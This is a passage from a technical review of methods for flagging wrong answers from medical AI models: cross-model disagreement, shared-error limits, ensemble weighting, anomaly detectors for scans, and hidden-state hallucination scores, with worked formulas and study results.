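The two middle rows have the same entropy, so no entropy cutoff can separate them. The vote corrects one model's repeated error without any flag when the other two models are right, but it discards the right diagnosis when two models share an error.

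Till and colleagues tested the method with 15 open models of 6 to 141 billion parameters on 11 sets of questions, including anatomy and virology, usually drawing 40 answers per question. They compared the AUROC of each of 586 teams of strong, similarly able models with that of the team's best member when it supplied all the answers. The team did better in 92% of cases, but by only 1.8% on average. The average gain over the median member was 5.6%. The median is arguably the fairer comparison, because a hospital often won't know in advance which model suits its patients best. Cambridge Consultants' *Teaming LLMs to detect and mitigate hallucinations* (2025), a summary by the company where most of the researchers worked, adds that they had not yet tried the method on the strongest models of the time.

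### How surprising one model's answer is to another

Cross-model perplexity needs only one answer. The first model writes a diagnosis, and a second model processes the question and that diagnosis in a single pass, without writing anything. At each token, the second model computes the probability it would have given to the token the first model chose. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, combine these probabilities in the usual perplexity formula:

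cross-model perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log pᵥ(token t))

Here T is the number of tokens in the answer, and pᵥ is the second model's probability for each token, given the question and the preceding tokens. A three-token diagnosis with a probability of 0.9 for each token has a perplexity of 1.11. If the first token's probability is 0.01 instead, the perplexity rises to 5.0. Only the second model has to provide probabilities, so a hospital could use an open model to check the text of a commercial one.

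Gorbett and Jana tested seven models with up to 8 billion parameters. On multiple-choice exam questions, cross-model perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's token entropy. On mathematical word problems, the figures were 0.62 and 0.58. Asking the second model to write its own answer and checking whether the two answers matched required far more computation. This method performed about as well as cross-model perplexity on the exam questions and much better on the mathematical problems, with an AUROC of 0.90.

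Cross-model perplexity can also penalise a correct but unexpected name for a disease, and it depends on the second model not sharing the first one's error. When Qwen2.5-7B checked Mistral-7B's answers to trivia questions, cross-model perplexity had an AUROC of 0.42, worse than guessing, while Mistral's own token entropy reached 0.85. The two models were almost equally accurate, and Gorbett and Jana attribute the failure to shared gaps in knowledge.

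### Separating a model's own variation from disagreement with others

A model's answers can differ from other models' answers because it answers at random or because it holds firmly to a different answer. Hamidieh and colleagues separate these two possibilities with three quantities:

self-disagreement = 1 − self-similarity

total uncertainty = 1 − cross-model similarity

cross-model part = total uncertainty − self-disagreement

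Self-similarity is the average similarity between pairs of answers from the model under test. Cross-model similarity is the average similarity between its answers and the other models' answers. Hamidieh and colleagues call self-disagreement "aleatoric" uncertainty and the cross-model part "epistemic" uncertainty.

Suppose a model's answers have a self-similarity of 0.95 and a cross-model similarity of 0.60. Its self-disagreement is 0.05, so it looks certain when judged alone. The total uncertainty is 1 − 0.60 = 0.40, of which 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.35 comes from disagreement with other models. If the self-similarity were 0.65 instead, the total would still be 0.40, but the cross-model part would be only 0.05, because the model's answers would differ from each other almost as much as from other models' answers.

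The total does not depend on self-similarity, so a system that needs only a warning score can compute the total directly. The subtraction shows where the disagreement comes from.

The experiment used five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, each from a different developer (Gemma, Granite, Llama, Mistral and Qwen). The ten tasks covered question answering, mathematics, translation and summarisation, with 100 prompts each, and none was specifically medical. To use the same number of answers for each measure, Hamidieh and colleagues computed total uncertainty from two answers by each of the five models and self-disagreement from ten answers by one model. They measured similarity by converting each answer to a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and used a larger Llama model to judge which answers were correct.

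Across all models and tasks, total uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.746, compared with 0.707 for self-disagreement. The gain varied widely by task. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, the average AUROC rose from 0.58 to 0.73. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, it rose only from 0.53 to 0.56. Many training texts presumably repeat those misconceptions, which may explain the small gain, but Hamidieh and colleagues attribute it to the variety of acceptable answers. Total uncertainty did worse than self-disagreement in eight of the 50 combinations of model and task, five of which involved Llama.

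A large gain in AUROC can bring only a modest gain in accuracy. When the system withheld the most uncertain fifth of its HotpotQA answers, 69.2% of the remaining answers were correct if it ranked them by total uncertainty, compared with 66.2% if it ranked them by self-disagreement.

The cross-model part was most useful when the model's self-disagreement was low. Hamidieh and colleagues split the answers into three equal groups by self-disagreement. In the lowest group, wrong answers had a clearly larger cross-model part than correct ones. This gap was also present among the 5% of answers with the least self-disagreement, and it narrowed as self-disagreement rose. Some earlier systems consulted a second model only when the first was uncertain, and these results suggest that such systems skip many of the cases where a second model would help most.

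The cross-model part also worked better on tasks where the models tended to answer the same questions correctly (a correlation of 0.72 across the tasks). On such tasks, correct answers resemble each other, while wrong answers vary. In summarisation, good answers also vary, so disagreement is a weak sign of error. The method will therefore probably work better for a single named diagnosis than for a long radiology report. Similarity of meaning is also a risky measure in medicine, since "fracture of the left hip" and "fracture of the right hip" differ by only one word.

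### The limit set by shared errors

Suppose two models each misdiagnose 100 of 1,000 patients, and on 40 of those patients they give the same wrong diagnosis. The second model can contradict the first on at most 60 of its 100 errors. No rule that compares their diagnoses can catch more than 60%, however cleverly it sets its cutoff:

limit = 1 − shared error rate / error rate of the model under test = 1 − 0.04/0.10 = 0.60

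Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, derive this limit for the more accurate of two models. In a larger ensemble, the shared errors are the cases in which every model gives the same wrong diagnosis. Scores based on probabilities or repeated answers can occasionally do better, because a second model may prefer the same wrong diagnosis but with less confidence.

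The limit depends on the correlation between the models' errors. For questions with only one possible wrong answer, such as whether a claim is true, Gorbett and colleagues give the shared error rate as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation. If both models err 10% of the time, this simplifies to 0.01 + 0.09ρ:

| Correlation of errors | Shared errors per 1,000 cases | Largest share of one model's errors that disagreement can expose |
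|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 10 | 90% |
| 0.26 | 33 | 67% |
| 0.33 | 40 | 60% |
| 0.36 | 42 | 58% |
| 1 (identical) | 100 | 0% |

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models of 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, using probes to read each model's judgment of true and false claims from its internal states. The average correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same model family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% for same-family pairs to 8.9% for different-family pairs. With a different type of probe, it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%, even though the correlation again fell. Choosing a model from another family can therefore lower the correlation without reducing shared errors, because shared errors also depend on each model's error rate.

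With three or more models, correlations between pairs no longer determine the limit. Suppose three models each err on 100 of 1,000 cases and each pair shares 40 errors, which fixes the pairwise correlations. If all three fail on the same 40 cases, the limit is 60%. If each pair shares a different 40, at least one model dissents on every error and the limit is 100%.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that models fail together more often than their pairwise correlations imply. All 67 models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematical problems (5.2%), whereas a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% is a rough estimate because it rests on so few problems. Voting cannot choose the right answer when every model is wrong, but disagreement still produces a warning if the models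 give different wrong answers.

### How often language models share errors

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the wrong answers of hundreds of models on multiple-choice exam questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. Among 71 models in one collection, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. Among 349 models in another collection, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced a connection between the two models.

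Both collections predate current models. If the link with accuracy still holds, better models will make fewer errors but share a larger proportion of them. Till and colleagues found that teams of stronger models gained more from pooling, which seems to conflict with this. They suggest that a stronger model also repeats its own errors more consistently, so asking it again helps less and adding a second model helps more, even if the two share some errors. Their experiment did not test this explanation directly.

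Studies of medical questions are smaller and disagree:

- In *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, whenever two or more models erred on a question, they gave the same wrong answer. When asked for the smallest human chromosome, for example, all the models that erred chose chromosome 22. But only five questions produced two or more errors.
- In *Performance of Large Language Models in the Non-English Context*, six models all failed on 16 questions from Chinese medical exams. They gave identical wrong answers on three of these and differing ones on 13, so disagreement could have exposed most of the joint failures.
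- In *Comparative performance of DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 on China's National Medical Licensing Examination*, two models from the same developer made 999 and 1,014 errors, with 715 questions in common. If they chose the same wrong option on all 715, V3 could have exposed only 28% of R1's errors.
- In *Benchmarking the performance of large language models on medical genetics questions*, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 tended to fail on different questions, but they made only five to nine errors each on 233 questions.

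The most useful medical data come from *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), which tested four ensembles of three models each on 200 written radiology questions. Without reference material, all three models in an ensemble chose the same wrong option on an average of 5.9% of questions. In the ensemble of Llama-3.3-70B, Mistral-Large-3 and DeepSeek-R1, the majority vote was wrong on 29 questions, and the three models were unanimous on 14 of them. Flagging every question on which the models disagreed could therefore have caught at most 15 of the 29 wrong votes, or 52%.

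Giving that ensemble articles retrieved from the radiology website Radiopaedia reduced its wrong votes to 26, but 18 of these were unanimous. Disagreement could therefore have caught at most 31% of the wrong votes, down from a higher share without the articles. All three models received the same articles, so one misleading passage could have misled all of them. In another ensemble, this maximum fell only from 67% to 61%. The counts are small, but they suggest that models sharing a search tool are less independent than they appear.

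Developers can choose ensemble members that share fewer errors. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) collected 38 models' replies to 100 open-ended prompts and compressed them with a file-compression program. If two models' replies compress much better together than separately, they share patterns of construction. After correcting for reply length and the mix of characters, they found that pairs of models that shared fewer patterns also shared fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. Differences in the replies' meaning did not predict fewer shared errors once they accounted for these patterns. Under majority vote, groups of five models chosen for sharing few patterns gave about one in ten fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups.

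Physicians are another source of independent opinions. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared five older models with physicians on 2,133 written cases. When a model's list of five diagnoses omitted the correct one, an individual physician's list included it 30% to 38% of the time, even though four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician.

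Some shared errors can be detected even when models agree. Gorbett and colleagues gave two models pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error, even if the correct answer is unknown. After a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, this method detected 30% to 78% of shared errors in their written answers. It cannot detect a shared error when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

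### Weak members and the case for weighting

A weak second model creates the opposite problem, because it disagrees when the main model is right. Suppose again that the main model misdiagnoses 100 of 1,000 patients, and that whenever both models are wrong, they give the same wrong diagnosis.

| Errors by the second model | Shared errors | Main model's errors flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
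|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 60 | 60 | 50% |
| 300 | 40 | 60 | 260 | 19% |

The weaker model exposes the same 60 errors but raises more than four times as many false alarms. A rule that flags any disagreement gets worse as the ensemble grows, because each new model adds its own mistakes.

Llama's results on mathematical problems in Hamidieh and colleagues' experiment fit this pattern. Llama was the most accurate of the five models on these problems, answering 69% correctly, and comparing it with the others lowered its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.63. Till and colleagues also found that disagreement from weak models raised the entropy of correct answers. When they required teams to be well matched but not strong, the share of teams with a better AUROC than their best member fell from 92% to 68%.

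A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model. At least one model had the right answer 98.4% of the time, but the vote did not always select it. Wind and colleagues' ensembles also did slightly worse on average than their best members.

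The usual remedy is to give more weight to models with a better record. Suppose three models check a diagnosis, two reliable ones with a weight of 3 each and a weak one with a weight of 1. If the weak model disagrees with the other two, the weighted disagreement is 1/7, or 14%. If a reliable model disagrees with the other two, it is 3/7, or 43%. With a cutoff of 25%, the diagnosis is flagged only in the second case. With equal weights, the disagreement would be 33% in both cases, and both would be flagged.

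Zöller and colleagues set such weights from each model's accuracy on one fifth of their cases and tested them on the rest. They also gave a diagnosis less credit the lower a model ranked it. The weighted ensemble included the right diagnosis in its top five more often than any single model did, but its top diagnosis was right only as often as the best model's. The study tested the weights for choosing diagnoses, and they may not be the best ones for flagging suspect outputs.

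Hamidieh and colleagues weighted their five models equally because the models were of similar ability, and they argue that equal weights are appropriate only in that case. But a model's average record can mislead on an individual case. Till and colleagues point out that a model with rare expertise may be outvoted by others that learned the same false fact. Fixed weights would reduce that model's influence further if its overall record were poor, so they suggest also considering each model's confidence on each question. But if every model gives the same wrong diagnosis, the weighted dissent is zero whatever the weights.

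## How anomaly detectors work and why unusual is not the same as wrong

A check on the input can sometimes catch an error that several models share. For example, software that looked for an attachment could have stopped both Claude and GPT-5.4 from diagnosing melanoma without an image. Anomaly detectors, also called out-of-distribution detectors, extend this kind of check by scoring how much each new case differs from a reference set.

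A detector can measure a case at three points. It can compare the input image or text with the reference set before the model makes a diagnosis. It can compare features, which are the numbers the diagnostic model computes from the input on the way to an answer. It can also use the model's output, the scores assigned to each possible diagnosis.

An input detector works with any diagnostic system, including a closed commercial one, but it gives an image the same score whether the diagnosis is right or wrong. Ordinary inputs can also produce hallucinations. *HalluCXR* (2026) tested six vision-language models, and five of them reported abnormalities on normal chest X-rays with near-perfect confidence. An input detector would probably not flag a normal chest X-ray, since few inputs are more familiar. A scan from a new machine may look unusual and still get the right diagnosis, so flagging it would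 be a false alarm.

### Four anomaly scores

The simplest score uses the maximum class probability. A classifier first computes a raw score, or logit, ℓₖ for each possible finding, and then converts the logits to probabilities:

pₖ = exp(ℓₖ) / Σ exp(ℓⱼ)

The warning score is 1 minus the largest probability, as for a multiple-choice answer, so anomaly detection and uncertainty measurement overlap here.

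The energy score uses the logits directly, with natural logarithms:

energy = −log Σ exp(ℓₖ)

Suppose a model chooses among three findings. One image has logits of 8, 4 and 4, and another has logits of 2, −2 and −2. The largest probability is 0.96 for both images, because probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits. Energy also depends on how large the logits are, so it is −8.04 for the first image and −2.04 for the second. The second image's higher energy marks it as more unusual, because the image matches every finding only weakly.

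Mahalanobis distance measures how far a case lies from the centre of the reference set, taking into account how the features vary together:

D = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here x is the list of features for the new case, μ is the average list in the reference set, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which gives each feature's variance and how the features vary together. Suppose the two features are the sizes of the left and right lungs, each measured in standard deviations from the average, with a correlation of 0.9. A patient at (2, 2) has two large lungs, while a patient at (2, −2) has a large left lung and a small right one. Both points are 2.83 from the centre in ordinary distance.

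| Point | Calculation of D² | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | (4 + 4 − 2 × 0.9 × 4) / (1 − 0.9²) = 4.2 | 2.1 |
| (2, −2) | (4 + 4 + 2 × 0.9 × 4) / (1 − 0.9²) = 80 | 8.9 |

The second patient is over four times as far away, because when one lung is large, the other usually is too. Real detectors apply the same formula to hundreds of features. Detectors for classifiers often compute the distance to each known class and keep the smallest.

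Reconstruction error requires a generative model that learns to produce images like those in the reference set. The detector finds the closest version of a new image that the model can produce and measures the difference, often as the mean squared error (the average squared difference in pixel brightness). If the model has never learned to produce a metal implant, it may fill the space with ordinary tissue, and the error there will be large. The method fails when the model reproduces the anomaly accurately. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (Abdi, Caetano and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a common problem with medical images.

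### Far and near anomalies

A holiday photograph sent to a brain MRI model is a far anomaly, while a new disease that resembles a known one is a near anomaly. Researchers classify anomalies differently. In a test on chest X-rays, *CLASP* (2026) treats normal and pneumonia images from one collection as familiar, and everyday photographs, X-rays with other findings, and X-rays of children as anomalies. *MARVEL* (2026) ranks diseases missing from the training set as the hardest cases in its range, harder than changes in the type of scan. Researchers usually distinguish a change of appearance from a near anomaly, but a disease often shows up as a change of appearance. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a set of medical benchmarks, cites a review by Hong and colleagues, who doubt that this distinction suits medical images.

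Anomalies that differ greatly from normal inputs can be very easy to detect. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), from the medical AI company VUNO, used 61,143 images to test whether a program could distinguish colour photographs of the back of the eye from other images, such as chest X-rays and skin photographs. Both a neural network and a much simpler program reached an AUROC of 1.000. The simpler program used 39 hand-designed features, including whether the image was round and had dark corners. But both programs were trained on examples of the unwanted images, so the test doesn't show how they would handle kinds of image that were missing from their training data.

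Near anomalies are harder to detect than far ones. Abdi and colleagues used a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images. Their detector adds noise to a new image in five steps and measures how the model's estimate of the noise changes over those steps. They tested it on six medical image sets, including blood cells, skin lesions and chest X-rays. Near anomalies came from classes they had left out of the reference set, and far anomalies came from the other image sets. *Safeguarding AI in Medical Imaging* (2025) made a similar comparison with a different generative model.

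| Detector | AUROC on near anomalies | AUROC on far anomalies |
|---|---|---|
| Abdi and colleagues, six image sets | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Earlier energy-based model, four of those sets | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| *Safeguarding AI in Medical Imaging* | 0.90 | 1.00 |

Not every result follows these averages. With the Covid-19 X-rays as the reference set, Abdi and colleagues' detector had an AUROC of 0.89 on near anomalies but only 0.71 on far ones. An image that looks obviously out of place to a person may not be far from the reference images in the numbers a detector uses.

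Even these near anomalies may be too easy a test. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) argues that standard benchmarks don't give enough assurance when familiar and unfamiliar cases overlap heavily. It proposes tests with the greatest possible overlap, such as the same face with a different expression. A medical equivalent might be two scans of one patient, before and after a small tumour appears.

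### The "wrong questions" objection

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that better scores won't solve the problem of detecting inputs from outside the training data. Maximum probability and energy measure how confidently a model assigns one of its known labels, while Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual the model's features are. None of these scores measures whether the input came from outside the training data, and training doesn't push a model to learn features that would reveal this unless they are needed to separate its known classes.

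To demonstrate the problem, they trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and showed it dogs. The classifier was about 95% accurate on its three known classes. It had not been trained to distinguish cats from dogs, and its features for the two overlapped almost entirely. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537 for detecting the dogs, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. The medical analogue would be a classifier trained to separate pneumonia from healthy lungs that is then given images of a lung disease absent from its training data, with shadows similar to those of pneumonia.

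Scores based on the output also failed often. Li and colleagues tested 14 models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and set each cutoff so that 95% of familiar images passed. On average, more than 60% of the unfamiliar images passed too. A text model that compares pairs of sentences was 96.3% accurate on familiar pairs, but more than 90% of pairs from two other collections passed as familiar.

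Anomaly detectors can also flag familiar inputs. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so a model is rightly unsure which label to choose. When Li and colleagues compared only these photographs with unfamiliar ones, the AUROC was around 0.6. A chest X-ray showing both pneumonia and a collapsed lung could cause the same problem for a model that must pick one diagnosis.

To estimate how much of the error is unavoidable, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on features from both familiar and unfamiliar images, which gave it information that no real detector has in advance. It still could not separate the two groups perfectly. Even with the largest model, which had trained on internet-scale data, the AUROC fell more than 0.05 short of 1 on a difficult test. A more flexible classifier might do somewhat better. Restricting Mahalanobis distance to the most useful combinations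 of features raised its AUROC by more than 0.10 on average. But those combinations differed between kinds of anomaly, so a hospital can't choose them for a disease it has not yet seen.

The usual remedies have limits of their own:

- Developers can add an "other" class and train the model on examples of it. Li and colleagues trained a model to distinguish keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "other". It recognised bottles and cans as "other", but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.
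- They can train the model to be unsure about a set of unusual images. This improved detection on most tests, but cut accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects with a changed appearance. A hospital that changed scanners might pay a similar price.
- They can use a generative model to compute how probable an image is, and flag improbable ones. Li and colleagues found that models that fit the familiar data better were sometimes worse at detecting anomalies. To judge whether an image came from elsewhere, a detector also needs to know how probable it would be there.

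Abdi and colleagues tested GLOW, a generative model that computes exact image probabilities, on medical images. Its average AUROC on far anomalies was 0.35. With Covid-19 X-rays as the reference set, it was 0.09, because the model nearly always assigned higher probabilities to images from other collections than to the X-rays it was trained on.

Ensembles have a related problem, because disagreement among copies of one model shrinks as the training data grow, even though new diseases can still appear. In an experiment that approximated such an ensemble, Li and colleagues found that detection got worse as they added familiar data.

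Tifrea, Stavarache and Yang, in *Novel disease detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement*, try to produce the missing disagreement deliberately. They give the ensemble a batch of unlabelled images, some familiar and some from new classes, and train its members to disagree with each other, with a constraint that confines the disagreement to the new classes. They report that this clearly outperformed existing methods on medical images, including methods that had seen known anomalies during training. But the batch has to contain some cases of the new disease, so the method is better suited to reviewing a month of hospital scans than to catching the first patient.

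The best reply to the objection is that a hospital may not need to know where an input came from. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, argue that detecting unfamiliar inputs and detecting hallucinations are both problems of measuring a model's uncertainty. On this view, a score that ignores a harmless change of scanner and rises only when the model has difficulty is better than one that reacts to every change. Li and colleagues partly agree, since they would rather have models handle images from a new hospital correctly than just flag them. They also accept that training on many classes generally improves detection. But the reply doesn't help when a model confidently calls a dog a cat, because its confidence gives no warning of either the error or the unfamiliar input.

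### Why a detector's ranking does not carry over

The detector that leads published benchmarks may not be the best choice for a hospital. In *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026) tested seven detectors with three vision-language models and 17 sets of familiar images, including birds, food, handwritten digits and satellite photographs. The best detector changed with the images and the model. With a cutoff that let 95% of familiar images pass, every detector missed more than 80% of anomalies on at least one image set.

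Some anomaly detectors measure how strongly an image matches its best label, and others measure how far that label stands out from the rest. De la Jara and colleagues call these measures level and sharpness. On bird photographs, a detector based on sharpness missed 23% of anomalies, while one based on level missed 2%. On ImageNet, sharpness worked better.

A third type of detector also compares each image with a long list of unrelated words. Its miss rate for anomalies was 13 percentage points lower than the sharpness detector's on ImageNet but 38 points higher on handwritten digits. The words suited everyday photographs, and the method picked almost the same ones for every image set.

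De la Jara and colleagues propose combining an existing detector with measures of level and sharpness. They convert each of the three scores to a percentile among familiar images and keep the most anomalous one. This lowered the average share of missed anomalies from 42.6% to 30.5% for the sharpness detector.

Medical images add to the difficulty because most detectors were developed on everyday photographs. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) therefore retuned its detectors' settings for each benchmark, using sample anomalies where the benchmark supplied them. A hospital would have to collect its own sample anomalies. The generative model's training data matter too. When Abdi and colleagues trained theirs on ImageNet, its AUROC for detecting pneumonia was 0.46, worse than guessing. Training on microscope images of tissue raised it to 0.87, although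 those look nothing like chest X-rays. Training on a more varied pool of several medical image sets gave only 0.60.

### Two detectors for medical images

Woodland, Altaie and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Modeling for Interpretable Anomaly Detection in Medical Imaging*, trained the generative model StyleGAN2 on 112,120 chest X-rays from one public collection and tested whether it could find unsuitable images in another. For each of 2,036 test images, the program adjusted the model's input over 1,000 steps to make the generated image match the test image as closely as possible. The researchers scored the remaining difference using mean squared error, which compares the images pixel by pixel, and Wasserstein distance, which compares the spread of brightness values regardless of position. The baseline was 1,000 ordinary frontal X-rays.

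| Anomaly | Test images | AUROC, mean squared error | AUROC, Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge-filtered image | 250 | 0.98 | 0.57 |
| Black and white inverted | 250 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| At least half of a lung missing | 250 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| Ribs hidden by processing | 250 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Head not at the top | 23 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| No visible anatomy | 13 | 0.62 | 0.63 |

The better score for each of the six anomalies gave an average AUROC of 0.82. The worst result was for images with no anatomy, which is perhaps the most surprising because such images are plainly useless for diagnosis. Six of these 13 images were completely black, and StyleGAN2 could reproduce a black image almost perfectly. The method works better when an image contains something new than when something is missing. Blank images are among the inputs that lead language models to invent findings, so a hospital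 would need a separate check for them.

The same study covered abdominal CT scans, where Wasserstein distance was the better score. The AUROC was 1.00 for brain slices but only 0.69 for liver scans with needles and 0.67 for those with ascites, a build-up of fluid in the abdomen. Needles and ascites matter more in practice, because metal objects and fluid had caused an earlier liver-outlining model to fail.

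Kadhim, Rogowski and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning-based self-supervised detection and localization of magnetic resonance imaging anomalies*, built an anomaly detector for radiotherapy. Some hospitals plan prostate treatment from an MRI scan alone, and use AI to generate the CT image needed to calculate the radiation dose. They show that for a patient with a metal hip implant, clinically approved software produced a CT image with missing bone and invented soft tissue. The manufacturer does not intend the software for patients with implants, and a detector could in principle stop such scans before they reach the software.

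Their detector learned from normal scans only, 384 of them from prostate patients on a single scanner. One network compresses each slice into a grid of codes. A second network learns to predict hidden codes from their neighbours, much as a language model predicts missing words. For a new scan, the detector combines two measurements:

- It hides some of the codes, replaces them with predicted ones and rebuilds the image. Large differences from the original mark a possible anomaly. This worked best for motion, noise and other faults that affect the whole image.
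- It computes how improbable each original code was, given its neighbours. This worked best for objects such as hip implants.

The anomaly score is the number of pixels that either measurement marks as suspicious, added up over 12 central slices. The detector reached an AUROC of 0.97 on 242 artificial faults, such as blur and motion, that Kadhim and colleagues had added to normal scans. On 36 real anomalies, including implants and cropped scans, the AUROC was 0.95 (95% confidence interval 0.90 to 1.00). A separate version for brain scans reached 0.81 on 255 anomalies. That figure may be optimistic because, for brain scans with a marked abnormality, the researchers chose the slice where it was largest.

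At a cutoff with 5% false alarms, the detector caught about 91% of both the artificial and the real anomalies. If 10 of 1,000 scans were anomalous, it would flag about 9 of them along with 50 normal scans, so only about 15% of its flags would be right. It missed all five patients with a hydrogel spacer, a soft implant that separates the prostate from the rectum. Missing five of 36 real anomalies would limit sensitivity to 86%, so the 91% figure probably refers to a different cutoff or set of cases.

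Kadhim and colleagues did not test whether a high anomaly score predicts errors in the generated CT images or later planning steps, or whether scans that pass give reliable results. They cite a prostate MRI study by Liu, Lou and colleagues (2022) in which cancer detection got worse as uncertainty rose. Without such evidence, an AUROC of 0.97 measures how well a detector finds unusual scans, not wrong outputs.

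### Hallucination as an anomaly inside the model

Another approach applies the same scores to the model's behaviour as it writes an answer. If the model's hidden states are unusual when it hallucinates, a detector could flag the answer even when the input is ordinary. Many anomaly detectors need only a reference set of normal cases, not the labelled wrong answers that supervised probes require.

The most direct method computes the Mahalanobis distance between a new answer's hidden state and the centre of a reference set. Kang and colleagues note that this requires a model the hospital runs itself. An answer can also be far from the centre just because its subject is rare. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) includes a version that subtracts the distance to a broad collection of general text, so that rarity alone counts for less. *Bolster Hallucination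 Detection via Prompt-Guided Data Augmentation* (2025) compares the distance to truthful answers with the distance to hallucinated ones. It gets both groups without human labels by prompting a model to write true and false answers, but falsehoods written on request may not resemble a model's ordinary mistakes.

Liu and colleagues adapted two scores from image classification by treating each next token as a class. One score measures the distance to the nearest decision boundaries, or how far the hidden state would have to move before a different token became the most probable. For the chosen token a and an alternative b, the approximate distance is

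d = (ℓₐ − ℓᵦ) / ‖wₐ − wᵦ‖

The numerator is the gap between the two logits, and w is the list of weights the model uses to score each token. The detector scales these distances, averages them over likely alternatives and over the whole answer, and flags answers with small averages. On commonsense questions answered by Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, this score had an AUROC of 0.69, a modest gain over 0.63 for perplexity. Because the score depends on how close the model came to choosing another token, it will probably miss an error the model repeats confidently.

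In *Anatomy of a Lie*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a broader version on vision-language models. They asked each model to describe the evidence in a photograph before answering yes or no, then measured the uncertainty in the description, the uncertainty in the answer, and how much the image changed the answer's probability once the description was given. They modelled the usual range of these measurements for correct answers and flagged answers outside it. Across four open models, the method's average AUROC was 0.858, compared with 0.709 for semantic entropy and 0.791 for a supervised probe.

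Results ranged from 0.776 for Qwen2-VL to 0.947 for Idefics2. For Qwen2-VL and DeepSeek-VL, many hallucinations had the same measurements as correct answers. Xiong and colleagues call these "confident lies" and conclude that a wrong answer can come from a seemingly normal process. The last of the three measurements could also fail if no image is attached, because removing the image would change nothing and the measurement would be zero, the value the researchers consider ideal.

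Most of this evidence comes from general questions and everyday photographs. *D-Score* (2026), which looks for hallucinations in how hidden states vary, used two general collections of annotated text and reported results from each model's best layer, which a hospital would need labelled cases to find. Evidence from radiology is less direct. *Process Reward Models for Sentence-Level Verification of LVLM Radiology Reports* (2025) trained a separate model to check each sentence of an AI-written report. This model detected hallucinations better than the comparison methods, some of which used the report-writing model's internal states.

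## Experiments on medical questions

Much of the evidence on all three signals comes from trivia, mathematics and everyday photographs. Medical questions with known answers allow a more direct test. A text model answers each question, and researchers mark the answers against a key. A useful signal gives wrong answers higher warning scores than right ones.

### Ten answers to each question

Eryılmaz, Bahn and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Disagreement Detects Unreliable Large Language Model Responses in Medical Question Answering*, tested seven open-weight models, which a hospital can download and run itself. They registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to report only the favourable results. In one part of the experiment they asked each question ten times and used the entropy of the answers as the warning score. Four of their five datasets gave these results:

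| Dataset | Task | AUROC | Gain in accuracy after withholding the less certain half |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongHealth | Answer questions about long, fictional patient records | 0.73 | 10.2 points |
| BioASQ | Answer biomedical research questions | 0.69 | 10.3 points |
| PubMedQA | Answer yes, no or maybe from a research abstract | 0.58 | 4.9 points |
| MIMIC-IV-ED | Predict where emergency patients went next, such as home or a ward | 0.56 | 4.3 points |

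The spread reflects how much more consistent the models' answers were when right than when wrong. On LongHealth, a model's repeated answers agreed with each other 94% of the time when it was right and 77% of the time when it was wrong. On the emergency cases the figures were 83% and 79%, so agreement did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. Whether staff admit a patient may depend on things the record leaves out, such as a free bed or someone at home to help, and a model without this information can give the same wrong answer every time.

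Even a weak signal has some value. If a clinician took over the 500 of 1,000 emergency cases on which the model is least certain, the other 500 answers would contain about 22 fewer errors than 500 chosen at random. On LongHealth, the difference would be 51 errors.

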